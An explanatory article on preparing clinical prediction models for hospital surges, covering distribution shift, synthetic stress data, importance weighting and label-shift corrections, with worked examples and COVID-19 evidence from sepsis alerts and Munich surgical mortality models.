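# Training clinical AI models for extreme patient surges: distribution shift and synthetic stress data

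## Clinical prediction models, patient surges and the argument for synthetic training data

A clinical prediction model uses data that staff have already recorded to estimate how likely it is that a patient has a disease or will have an outcome such as sepsis, death or a long hospital stay. Hospitals use these models to trigger alerts and plan care. Developers build them from the records of past patients, most of whom arrived on fairly ordinary days. An epidemic or a disaster can fill a hospital with different, sicker patients and leave too few staff to care for them. Some researchers propose preparing the models for such a crisis by generating artificial records of one and adding them to the training data.

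### What a model learns, and what a held-out test measures

*Generating synthetic electronic health record data using agent-based models* (Delos Reyes, Capurro and Geard, 2026) gives a typical example. Its models make a yes-or-no prediction of whether a patient arriving at the emergency department will stay longer than four hours. They use the information in the record at that point: age, vital signs, main complaint, other illnesses, earlier admissions and an urgency score. The data come from a Boston hospital with 425,087 recorded emergency stays between 2011 and 2019.

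Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers until its answers fit the known outcomes as well as possible. The researchers trained the models on 80 percent of the patients and held back the other 20 percent to check that the models had not just memorised their examples. On the held-out patients, the three types of model found between 92 and 95 percent of the long stays.

That result is solid evidence about emergency patients in Boston in the 2010s, but much weaker evidence about anything else. A held-out score is an average over the situations in the records, weighted by how often each occurs. If one percent of the records come from disastrous nights and the model gets every one of those patients wrong, its accuracy drops by at most one percentage point. If no records come from such nights, the score is unaffected by how badly the model would do on them.

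In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) measured how narrow a range of cases the usual test covers. They used intensive-care records and the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the values in one dataset would have to move to turn it into another. The ordinary test split was 12.4 from the training data, while test cases they constructed with several vital signs in dangerous ranges at once were 33.4 away. Each individual value in the constructed cases was within the range already in the dataset, but the ordinary test had missed these combinations.

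The Boston models also have no inputs describing system load, the pressure on beds, staff and tests. Two patients with identical records therefore get identical predictions, even if one arrives when the hospital is quiet and the other when it is overcrowded. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "external validation" for testing on patients from another place or a later period. Such testing can expose this kind of weakness, but only where somebody has already recorded the relevant conditions.

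### The basic measures, on eight patients

The eight patients in the table are invented to show how researchers score a model. The model has predicted each patient's risk of deteriorating. The last two columns show the same patients' outcomes if they arrive in an ordinary week and if they arrive in a week when the hospital is overwhelmed. The predicted risks are the same in both weeks because the patients' records are the same.

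| Patient | Predicted risk | Deteriorates, ordinary week | Deteriorates, overwhelmed week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.60 | no | yes |
| C | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| D | 0.40 | no | no |
| E | 0.30 | yes | yes |
| F | 0.20 | no | yes |
| G | 0.15 | no | yes |
| H | 0.05 | no | no |

Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who deteriorate above those who don't, and it is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). In the ordinary week, three patients deteriorated and five did not, which gives 15 pairs of one patient from each group. The patient who deteriorated had the higher predicted risk in 12 of those pairs, so the AUROC is 12/15, or 0.80. Random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

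Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The eight risks add up to 3.0 and three patients deteriorated, so the model is right on average. A stricter check is whether about a fifth of all patients with a predicted risk of 0.20 deteriorate, but eight patients are far too few to test this. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of dividing every risk by 100, which leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged but lowers patient A's predicted risk to below one percent.

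A hospital turns predicted risks into action by setting an alert threshold. At a threshold of 0.35, patients A to D set off the alert. Two of those four deteriorate, so precision is 0.50. Recall is the share of deteriorating patients that the alert catches, here two of three, or 0.67. At a threshold of 0.70, only A sets off the alert, so precision rises to 1 and recall falls to 0.33. Choosing the threshold is a medical decision that weighs the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm. A threshold of 0.10 means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true one.

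In the overwhelmed week, six patients deteriorate instead of three. The AUROC slips from 0.80 to 0.75, a drop that would cause little concern. Precision at the 0.35 threshold rises to 0.75, so anyone watching precision alone would conclude that the model had improved. But recall falls to 0.50, the alert misses three patients instead of one, and the predicted number of deteriorations is only half the actual number.

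One number is therefore not enough to judge a model's performance. The journal version of the guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists four essentials: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness that weighs misses against false alarms, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome.

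The Epic Sepsis Model, an alert that Epic Systems supplies with its hospital records software, is a real example of this problem. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* studied version 2 in 227,091 hospital stays across four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, but also low precision and many alerts. These measures depend on how predictions are counted. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUROC of 0.86 for the same version when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis set in, and 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. Precision was 14.5 percent with the first method and 4 percent with the second. If the counting method changed between an ordinary month and a surge month, it could therefore alter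 the results more than the surge did.

### Surges, stress testing and stress training

A surge is a period when patient demand or severity far exceeds what the hospital normally handles and what the model's training data normally contain. Hospital planners define a surge by capacity. In *Hospital Surge Capacity Preparedness in Disasters and Emergencies*, a medical surge occurs once clinical need or patient numbers exceed the hospital's limits. *Triage, Surge Capacity, and Epidemic Emergency Unit* describes a 2019 dengue outbreak in which one emergency department went from about 150 patients a day to 300. The hospital brought in extra staff and, when that wasn't enough, turned the observation unit next door into an emergency ward.

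Planners also grade the response. *Rethinking preparedness planning in disaster emergency care* gives three levels: conventional, where the hospital works as usual; contingency, where it improvises with little effect on care; and crisis, where it can no longer meet its usual standards and does the best it can. The crisis level makes prediction difficult because outcomes depend on care as well as on the patient. A person who would have recovered in a properly staffed bed may not recover without one. Patients B, F and G in the table are examples.

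Synthetic surge data are artificial records or time series made to represent patient surges. A generator is any procedure that produces them, from resampling old records to simulating a whole hospital. Researchers can use the data in two quite different ways.

Stress testing measures how a prediction model performs under strain, without changing the model. Delos Reyes and colleagues did this with an agent-based model, a simulation in which individual patients compete for beds, clinicians and scanners under explicit rules. They ran their held-out patients through the simulated department with more arrivals, fewer clinicians or slower laboratory tests, then compared the trained models' predictions with the simulated lengths of stay and found that recall fell as the load rose.

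In stress training, developers include the synthetic records in the model's training data, so the model itself changes. Delos Reyes and colleagues mention this only as a possible later use of their simulator.

If the generator is wrong, a stress test produces a misleading grade, which people can examine and dispute before anyone acts on it. Stress training builds the same error into the model that is then used on the ward. A failed stress test also doesn't show that stress training would help. A model retrained on a simulator's output will usually do better on more output from the same simulator, but it may not do better with real patients.

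### The proposal

*Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) surveys synthetic data for rare events ranging from market crashes to floods. Its healthcare section suggests simulating outbreaks under varying assumptions about viral mutations, patients' other illnesses, vaccination and policy. Such data could "enable the training of AI models robust to extreme clinical surges", a benefit the survey lists last, after more robust public-health forecasting and stress tests of hospital infrastructure.

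Gu and colleagues cite no experiment for this proposal, and in the same passage they describe outbreaks as underexplored in research on synthetic data. In their table of applications, rare disease modelling is the only healthcare task with existing work, and infectious outbreaks are listed under future directions.

Reported tests from other fields are encouraging. The usual procedure is to add synthetic extremes to a real dataset, retrain the model, and compare its performance before and after. One group improved the detection of irregularities in financial markets this way, and another improved forecasts of flood discharge. But market irregularities and floods had happened before, so a generator had real events to learn from.

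*Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) distinguishes cases that are rare in the data, such as unusual brain tumours, from events that nobody has ever observed. A bad influenza season is close to the first kind, but a new pathogen is the second kind, so a generator has no examples to learn from and its developers have none to check its output against.

### Four premises

The case for stress training depends on four claims.

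1. Models trained on ordinary patients fail in surges, in ways that matter.
2. A generator can produce data that cover the relevant features of a future surge.
3. Training on those data improves the model's performance in a real surge.
4. Neither generator artifacts (patterns that come from the generator and not from patients or hospitals) nor losses on ordinary patients cancel the gain.

To establish premise 1, researchers need to score the same model in the same way before and during a surge, against patients' true outcomes. Alert counts alone are not enough. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alert in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the episode to distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it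 is used on. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the third week before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent, while the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35 percent. They did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

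Measuring a surge's effect on a model also requires a baseline. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers two county emergency departments in 2023, years after the first COVID-19 wave. At the recommended threshold, the alert had a recall of 14.7 percent and a precision of 7.6 percent within a six-hour window. A model that performs this badly in a year like 2023 could perform badly in a surge even if the surge had no effect on it. Whether a change in performance matters also depends on how the model is used. Doctors can tolerate poor calibration if they use the model only to rank patients for the last few beds, but not if a fixed threshold decides whether a nurse gets a call.

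Premise 2 is easy to confuse with realism. The simulated emergency department of Delos Reyes and colleagues reproduced the ordinary median stay almost exactly, at 5.81 hours against 5.85, which shows that it can imitate the conditions they calibrated it on. They acknowledge that validating the surge scenarios would require records from a real mass-casualty event. Strong evidence would come from finalizing a generator before a surge and then comparing its output with what happened: who the patients were, how they fared, which measurements staff skipped and how full the wards got. The generator needn't get everything right. A length-of-stay model may mostly need realistic crowding, whereas a mortality model also needs some account of what the disease does to the body. Gu and colleagues describe the underlying trade-off, in which generators that stick closely to past extremes miss new ones,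 while generators with more freedom can produce impossible scenarios.

Premise 3 needs a direct comparison between a model trained on ordinary records and one trained on the same records plus synthetic surge data, with both tested on real surge patients whose data was not used to build either model or the generator. *A novel pipeline for realistic synthetic longitudinal EHR data generation* has nearly this design. It trains models on real records, synthetic records or both, and tests them on held-out real records, but it does not include a surge. COVID-19 makes a retrospective version possible, with a generator restricted to data from before 2020 and a test on patients from 2020. However, anyone building the generator today knows roughly what 2020 looked like, and some of that knowledge will probably influence the scenarios.

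Premise 4 needs its own checks because artifacts can cause harm without being noticed. Suppose a generator writes every surge record without gaps, and many of its surge patients die. A model trained on these records may learn to treat a complete record as a sign of high risk. This is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for a reason that does not hold in use. In a real surge, overworked staff may well leave more gaps, and the model would then rate some of the sickest patients as low risk. To catch this, researchers have to compare synthetic records with real ones and test whether the model relies on the differences.

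They also have to retest the model on ordinary patients, because ordinary days far outnumber surge days. Suppose a hospital has 60 surge days in ten years, and stress training lets its model catch ten more patients on each of them, or 600 in total. If the training also makes the model miss one extra patient every five ordinary days, it will miss about 718 more over the same period. If every miss counts equally, the hospital would have done better to keep the original model, unless it could keep both versions and tell in time when to switch.

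## What changes in the data when an outbreak fills a hospital

A prediction model learns from pairs: a patient's recorded features, written x, and the patient's outcome, written y. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination, for example a feverish 70-year-old who turns out to have sepsis. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift (another name for distribution shift) as any difference in p(x, y) between the training data and the data in use. By that definition almost every outbreak causes one. What developers can do about it depends on which part of the distribution has changed, and they separate the parts by factorising it in one of two ways:

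p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x)

p(x, y) = p(y) × p(x|y)

The top line multiplies how common each kind of patient is, p(x), by the risk of the outcome for that kind of patient, p(y|x). The bottom line multiplies how common the outcome is, p(y), by how common each set of features is among patients with that outcome, p(x|y). Both are always true, but Moreno-Torres and colleagues choose between them by whether the features cause the outcome or the outcome causes the features. They use the bottom line for medical diagnosis because a disease causes its symptoms.

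### Covariate, label and concept shift

In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a hospital cancels planned operations at the start of an outbreak. Without those fairly healthy surgical patients, the average patient on the wards is older and sicker, but an 80-year-old with pneumonia is in as much danger as before. Wong and colleagues name cancelled operations as one possible reason a larger share of patients set off sepsis alerts in 2020.

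In label shift, the proportion of patients with each diagnosis, p(y), changes, but how each diagnosis appears in the data, p(x|y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia model trained on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1 percent of patients have the disease. In January the model flags 5 percent of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but it is much more common, so an ambiguous X-ray is more likely to indicate pneumonia and the true rate may be even higher than 5 percent.

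Label shift therefore changes p(y|x) as well, so the usual definitions overlap. The term concept shift is most useful for a change in p(y|x) that a change in the outcome's overall frequency cannot explain, such as when a new variant kills more patients with the same vital signs. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which the other factor must stay constant, and still rate concept shift as the hardest of the three. They set aside cases where both factors change at once, partly because they considered such cases rarer and "impossible to solve".

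Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*, studied routine blood samples from a hospital in Linz, Austria. About 4.5 percent of the cases from March to October 2020 had a positive COVID-19 test, compared with about 30 percent in November and December. The typical blood values of positive patients also changed over the year. The researchers add that new variants can change the relation between blood values and infection, and that a new test technology or a new threshold for a positive result can change which cases are labelled positive. Some of the difference between their 2019 and 2020 data comes from selection, because they kept a 2020 blood sample only if a COVID-19 test followed within 48 hours. The 2020 group is therefore weighted towards patients whom doctors already suspected of having the disease.

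### Fever and bacterial sepsis

The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alert in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* reports that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This can happen even if the number of sepsis cases stays the same, as an invented example shows. A hospital has 1,000 inpatients, of whom 100 have a fever, and 30 of those with a fever have bacterial sepsis. Then 300 more patients arrive with fever from a virus. For simplicity, none of the new patients has sepsis, and neither does anyone without a fever. The share of patients with fever who have sepsis falls from 30% to 7.5%.

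| | Before the outbreak | In the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatients | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Inpatients with fever | 100 | 400 |
| Inpatients with fever and sepsis | 30 | 30 |
| Risk of sepsis for a patient with fever | 30% | 7.5% |

A model whose only input is fever still gives each feverish patient a 30 percent risk. Its predictions add up to 120 cases of sepsis, four times the actual 30. For this model, the outbreak is a concept shift, because the risk for patients with the same recorded features has changed. The number of feverish patients has also changed, so the outbreak is one of the combined cases that Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside.

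Suppose the virus is already known and the model now receives the result of a perfect test for it. Suppose also that four of the original 100 feverish patients had the virus, and that none of those four had sepsis.

| | Patients before | Sepsis before | Patients in surge | Sepsis in surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, virus test negative | 96 | 30 | 96 | 30 |
| Fever, virus test positive | 4 | 0 | 304 | 0 |

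The risk in each row is the same before and during the surge, at 31 percent with a negative test and zero with a positive one. Only the number of patients in each row has changed, so the same outbreak is now a covariate shift. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) defines dataset shift only with respect to a particular set of features. We therefore can't say what kind of shift an outbreak causes without knowing the model's inputs.

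Adding a test does not guarantee this result. If the test misses a third of infections, about 101 virus patients end up in the negative row, and the risk of sepsis there falls from 31 to about 15 percent. Some virus patients may also catch a bacterial infection during a long stay, which would raise the risk in the positive row. For a new virus, there may be no test in the first weeks, when the hospital most needs one.

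### What staff measure, and how busy they are

A hospital record contains only what staff chose to measure. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish the features staff could observe from those they did observe. They call the process that connects the two "clinical presence", which is mainly which tests staff order and how long they wait between them. A change in this process, or clinical presence shift, can alter both the recorded features and the apparent risk for a given record, even if the patients and their illnesses stay the same.

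If doctors normally order a blood test only when a patient worries them, a model can learn to treat the existence of a result as a warning sign. When the hospital starts testing everyone with a fever during an outbreak, the existence of a result loses most of its predictive value. If the laboratory is overwhelmed and doctors stop ordering the test, a missing result no longer suggests that the patient is doing well.

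Jeanselme and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing weekday and weekend patients in one Boston hospital's intensive-care records. They used 21 laboratory tests from the first 24 hours of 31,692 patients' stays. Weekend patients who went on to do well had fewer kinds of test than similar weekday patients. The researchers then trained one set of models on weekday patients and another on an equal number of weekend patients, and tested both sets on the same held-out weekend patients. They measured discrimination with the C-index, which is similar to the AUROC but applies to predictions of when an event will happen.

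Removing information about the timing of tests did not make the model more portable, though developers often remove it for that purpose. At seven days, the C-index of a model that ignored timing differed by 0.032 between the weekday-trained and weekend-trained versions. The difference was 0.014 for a model that also learned to predict which tests would come next, and when. The standard deviations were 0.017 and 0.012, so the second model's advantage could be partly chance. A weekend is also a mild disturbance. The mathematical argument for the method covers only extremely small changes in the measurement process, and a hospital in crisis is well outside that range.

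Decisions about testing also determine which outcomes get into the data. If only some patients have a blood culture, nobody knows for certain which of the others had sepsis. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) handle this problem together with covariate shift. If staff test only one in five patients of some kind, each tested patient counts five times, to stand in for the four untested ones. This weighting works only if every kind of patient has some chance of being tested and, among patients with the same record, the choice of whom to test is unrelated to the outcome. A shortage of tests can break the first condition if the hospital stops testing mild cases, and the second if doctors save tests for patients who look ill in ways the record doesn't capture.

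System load raises a related difficulty, because it can change the outcome as well as the record. If s stands for the load, the risk that a model learns without seeing s is an average over the loads in its training data:

p(y|x) = sum over s of p(y|x, s) × p(s|x)

Suppose a certain kind of patient has a 10 percent risk of dying on a normal day and a 25 percent risk when the hospital is overwhelmed. If 2 percent of such patients in the training data came on overwhelmed days, the model learns a risk of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 25, or 10.3 percent. In a surge that overwhelms the hospital every day, the true risk is 25 percent. This is a concept shift for a model without hospital load among its inputs, even though the effect of crowding is the same as before. Adding bed occupancy, patients per nurse or laboratory waiting times as inputs could turn it into a covariate shift, as the virus test did for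 fever, provided the old records include enough crowded days to learn from.

The weekend study is only indirect evidence of an effect of load. Jeanselme and colleagues cite earlier research that found worse outcomes in weekend patients, and they suggest that the availability of doctors and laboratories may explain the difference in testing. But patients who come to intensive care on a Saturday may also be sicker than those who come on a Tuesday, so comparing the two days can't separate the effect of staffing from the effect of illness. A simulation can vary the load while keeping the patients the same, as Delos Reyes and colleagues did in their simulated emergency department, but the size of the effect then depends on the rules they wrote.

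### Slow drift and new hospitals

Distribution shift also happens without an emergency. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* lists many everyday causes. For example, hospitals switch to a new system of diagnosis codes, or wider use of statins makes older models of heart disease inaccurate. A pneumonia model also does worse in hospitals where the rates and types of pneumonia differ from those in its training data.

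These cases fit the same equations as an outbreak, but hospitals usually have more time to respond. When drift is slow, they can retrain a model on recent patients with known outcomes. Before using a model in a new hospital, they can run it there and check its accuracy without showing its output to doctors. For seasonal problems, the letter suggests separate models for different times of year, which is possible because the seasons repeat.

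An outbreak leaves much less time. The jump in sepsis alerts that Wong and colleagues measured took only weeks. Developers of a model that predicts death within 30 days must wait 30 days for complete outcomes from the first surge patients, and by then the patients, treatments and testing rules may have changed again. A model retrained only on surge patients also faces another shift when the surge ends and ordinary patients return. For new diseases and other unexpected events, the letter recommends temporarily switching the model off or retraining it, depending on the cause.

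### Correcting a model with weights

If an outbreak causes only covariate shift, the old records still contain the right risks, but in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting fixes the proportions. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces its use for covariate shift to a paper by Shimodaira in 2000. Each old record counts in training according to how much more common that kind of patient is in the surge:

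w(x) = p_surge(x) / p_ordinary(x)

Suppose 50 percent of patients are over 70 in ordinary times and 80 percent are in a surge. Older patients then get a weight of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and younger ones a weight of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If a model makes errors on 20 percent of older patients and 10 percent of younger ones, its ordinary error rate is 15 percent. The weighted rate is 0.5 × 1.6 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 10, or 18 percent, which is the rate it would have in the surge. Developers can estimate this error before they know any outcomes from the surge, but they need to know the surge's mix of patients and assume that p(y|x) has not changed. Ulichney and Coston point out that developers cannot directly test that assumption with the available data.

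In the version of the fever example with a virus test, patients who test positive get a weight of (304/1,300)/(4/1,000), or about 58, and everyone else gets about 0.77. The weighted records then give the correct overall risk for fever, 7.5 percent. But this result depends heavily on the only four patients in the original records who tested positive. If one of them had sepsis, the estimated risk for patients with a positive test would be 25 percent, and the model would predict 76 cases of sepsis among 304 patients who have none.

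*Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a predictor can become overly sensitive to a single record in this way. In an experiment on artificial data, *Mandoline* (2021) found that when very few old records resembled the new ones, the weighted estimate could be worse than the uncorrected one. One remedy is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which shrinks the extremes but leaves part of the shift uncorrected. In a surge, it isn't safe to assume that the weights have an upper limit or that researchers know them exactly, but much of the existing theory assumes one or the other, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026).

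Label shift has its own correction, which adjusts the model's predictions and needs no retraining. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, use a form of it that follows from Bayes' theorem:

p_surge(y|x) ∝ p_ordinary(y|x) × p_surge(y) / p_ordinary(y)

The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose pneumonia rises from 2 to 10 percent of patients, and the model used to estimate a 10 percent risk of pneumonia from a certain X-ray. The weight for pneumonia is now 0.10 × 0.10/0.02, or 0.50, and the weight for no pneumonia is 0.90 × 0.90/0.98, or about 0.83. Dividing by their sum gives a risk of 0.50/1.33, or about 38 percent. The correction assumes that patients with pneumonia and patients without it each look the same as before, and that the model's original probabilities were reasonably accurate.

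The new frequency of the disease is often unknown, but Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate it without new diagnoses. Researchers use old data to measure how often the model flags patients with and without the disease, then calculate which mixture of the two groups would produce the share of flags they now see. If label shift is the only change, the estimate approaches the true frequency as the amount of data grows.

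The method can go badly wrong if the share of patients with sepsis is not the only thing that changes. In the fever example without the virus test, the hospital can see that 900 of its 1,300 patients have no fever. Before the outbreak, 900 of the 970 patients without sepsis had no fever. At that rate, 900 patients without fever imply 970 patients without sepsis, so the method counts the other 330 as sepsis cases.

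| Assumption about the surge | Estimated sepsis cases | Risk for a patient with fever |
|---|---|---|
| Only covariate shift | 120 | 30% |
| Only label shift | 330 | 82.5% |
| True values | 30 | 7.5% |

The label-shift correction moves the predicted risk in the wrong direction and makes the model much worse. Even using the true frequency of sepsis would barely help, lowering the predicted risk only from 30 to about 25 percent. The correction fails because the share of patients without sepsis who have a fever has risen from 7 to 29 percent.

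All three rows fit what the hospital can see before it has any diagnoses. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone can never distinguish covariate shift from label shift, so a hospital needs medical knowledge or confirmed diagnoses from the surge to choose between them. Here, blood cultures from 40 randomly chosen feverish patients would be enough, since about three would be positive if the bottom row is right and about 33 if the middle row is.

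*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) addresses the general problem of a hidden group of patients that becomes more or less common. The virus patients are such a group when the model has no virus test results. The researchers prove that the covariate and label corrections both give wrong answers in this situation, however much data there is. Their method reweights the hidden groups, and it needs no virus test if the old records contain suitable substitutes, such as doctors' summaries and an indirect sign of each patient's group. But it assumes that nothing has changed within each group and that every group in the new data was already present in the old data.

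### Patients who are missing from the old records

If the virus is new, the older records don't include the four virus patients. The weight for a feverish patient with a positive test is then 304/1,300 divided by zero, and there is no old record to apply it to. Importance weighting requires the support condition, which means that every kind of patient who could appear in the surge must also have had some chance, even a small one, of appearing in the training data.

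*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible relations between the old and new ranges of data: they match, the old contains the new, the new contains the old, or they partly overlap. Ordinary importance weighting works in the first two cases. An outbreak of a new disease usually means partial overlap, because patients with planned operations disappear while patients with the new disease arrive. The paper's method weights old records where the ranges overlap, but relies on new cases with known outcomes for everything outside the old range. A hospital would have to collect those cases during the surge.

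For outcomes, Lipton and colleagues similarly require the training data to contain every label that can occur later. A model trained to choose between bacterial pneumonia, asthma and heart failure cannot diagnose a new virus. The condition also applies to combinations of features, such as the dangerous sets of vital signs that Pias and colleagues constructed, and to system load. Ten years of records from a hospital that was never more than 95 percent full contain no direct evidence about care at 150 percent of capacity.

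Checking the support condition only on the recorded features can miss a new kind of patient. When fever is the model's only input, the condition holds because the old records include patients with and without fever, so every weight is finite. The model still overpredicts sepsis fourfold because it can't distinguish the new patients from earlier patients with fever. Adding the virus test as an input reveals that the old records lack these new patients, but it doesn't supply the missing data.

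### Which shifts old data can correct

| Change in the surge | What old records can supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| More of a familiar kind of patient | The risk for each kind | The new mix of patients |
| A familiar disease becomes more common | How patients with the disease look | Its new frequency |
| A familiar but unrecorded group grows | The group's risk, if some old records reveal who belonged to it | The group's new size, and a test or other sign of membership |
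| Staff measure different things | How testing used to relate to illness | The new testing rules, and outcomes under them |
| The hospital is overloaded | Outcomes on earlier crowded days, if someone recorded the load | Outcomes at loads beyond the old maximum |
| A new disease, variant or treatment | Risks for patients it does not affect | Its effect on the patients it does affect |

Even the top two rows need information from the surge. Anyone preparing a model in advance has to guess the mix of patients or the frequency of the disease, though the risks and symptoms can still come from real people. Synthetic surge data for a familiar disease may therefore need to be little more than old records in new proportions. If the disease is new, the designers of the generator also have to decide how dangerous it is and for whom, and a model trained on their data will learn those assumptions in the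 same way it learns patterns from real patients.

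## How clinical models performed when COVID-19 arrived

COVID-19 let researchers measure how much an outbreak worsens a model's predictions, both for models already in use and for models they could rebuild from old records. A model may lose discrimination or calibration, or it may set off more alerts than staff can handle, even if the alerts are correct. These problems don't always occur together.

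### More alerts in emptier hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, the percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours. Wong and colleagues collected its scores from 24 hospitals in four US health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They used an alert threshold of 6, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' timelines by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

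| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 1 week before | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, daily alerts rose by 43 percent while the number of patients fell by 35 percent. Patient numbers fell first. One week after the first case, the hospitals had about 1,200 fewer patients but almost the same number of alerts. This fits the cancellation of planned operations, since most of the missing patients were probably too healthy to set off an alert.

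Cancelled operations can raise the share of patients with an alert, but not the total number of alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the share would only have risen from 9 to 14 percent, and the total would have stayed at 953 a day. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from higher scores among the usual ones.

Those extra alerts may have been correct. More than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave died or had to move to intensive care, and even a perfectly accurate model would give more alerts if more patients were in danger. Suppose one alert in ten was correct before the pandemic, or about 95 a day. The alert counts don't show whether 136 of the 1,363 later alerts were correct, which would mean the model was as precise as before and caught more cases, or only 95, which would mean its precision had fallen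 to 7 percent.

The evidence about workload is clearer. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said they were getting too many. Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the study, led the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee. He said in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses had described the level of alerts as untenable, and that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many. The pause doesn't show whether the alerts had also become less accurate.

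Wong and colleagues note that many hospitals built their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could start the wrong routine for a patient with a virus. After COVID-19 arrived, the share of patients with alerts generally rose at larger hospitals, while the change varied among smaller ones.

### Deaths after surgery in Munich

Researchers need outcomes as well as alerts to measure accuracy. Andonov, Ulm and colleagues had both for a university hospital in Munich (*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, 2023). They predicted which patients would die in hospital after non-cardiac surgery, using only information available before the operation. Their pre-pandemic dataset covered 107,468 patients from June 2014 to March 2020, some of whom they held back for testing. They then tested the same models on patients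 from four later periods.

The researchers compared XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, with a deep neural network. Besides the AUROC, they calculated the AUPR (area under the precision-recall curve), which is roughly a model's average precision across all levels of recall. About 1 percent of patients died in each period, so a random ranking would have an AUPR of about 0.01.

| Test patients | XGBoost AUROC | XGBoost AUPR | Neural network AUROC | Neural network AUPR |
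|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 0.951 | 0.144 | 0.942 | 0.187 |
| First wave, April–May 2020 | 0.914 | 0.074 | 0.914 | 0.074 |
| June–September 2020 | 0.931 | 0.150 | 0.907 | 0.160 |
| Second wave, October 2020–May 2021 | 0.944 | 0.177 | 0.958 | 0.193 |
| June–October 2021 | 0.944 | 0.118 | 0.899 | 0.145 |

Both models did worse in the first wave, when the AUPR fell by half or more, and both did well again in the second. Only 22 of the 2,251 first-wave patients died, so the apparent temporary failure could be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for XGBoost's first-wave AUROC, 0.871 to 0.957, includes the pre-pandemic value. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten, according to a rough calculation from the published intervals.

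The results at a fixed threshold show more clearly what went wrong. XGBoost apparently still identified the patients who would die, but it also flagged many more who survived. It caught 72 percent of deaths before the pandemic and 77 percent (17 of 22) in the first wave. Its false alarms rose from 7.3 to 10.6 percent of survivors, the only statistically clear change at that threshold. Among the 2,229 first-wave survivors, this means about 236 false alarms instead of 163.

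Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, repeated the exercise at the same hospital with software that builds models automatically. It produced 269 models of several types from 102,666 cases between 2014 and 2019. The average AUROC was 0.92 for patients from January to March 2020 and 0.87 for those from April and May, while the average AUPR fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The researchers also tried giving recent patients more weight in training, training only on the last six months of 2019, and rescaling the inputs, but none of these prevented the drop.

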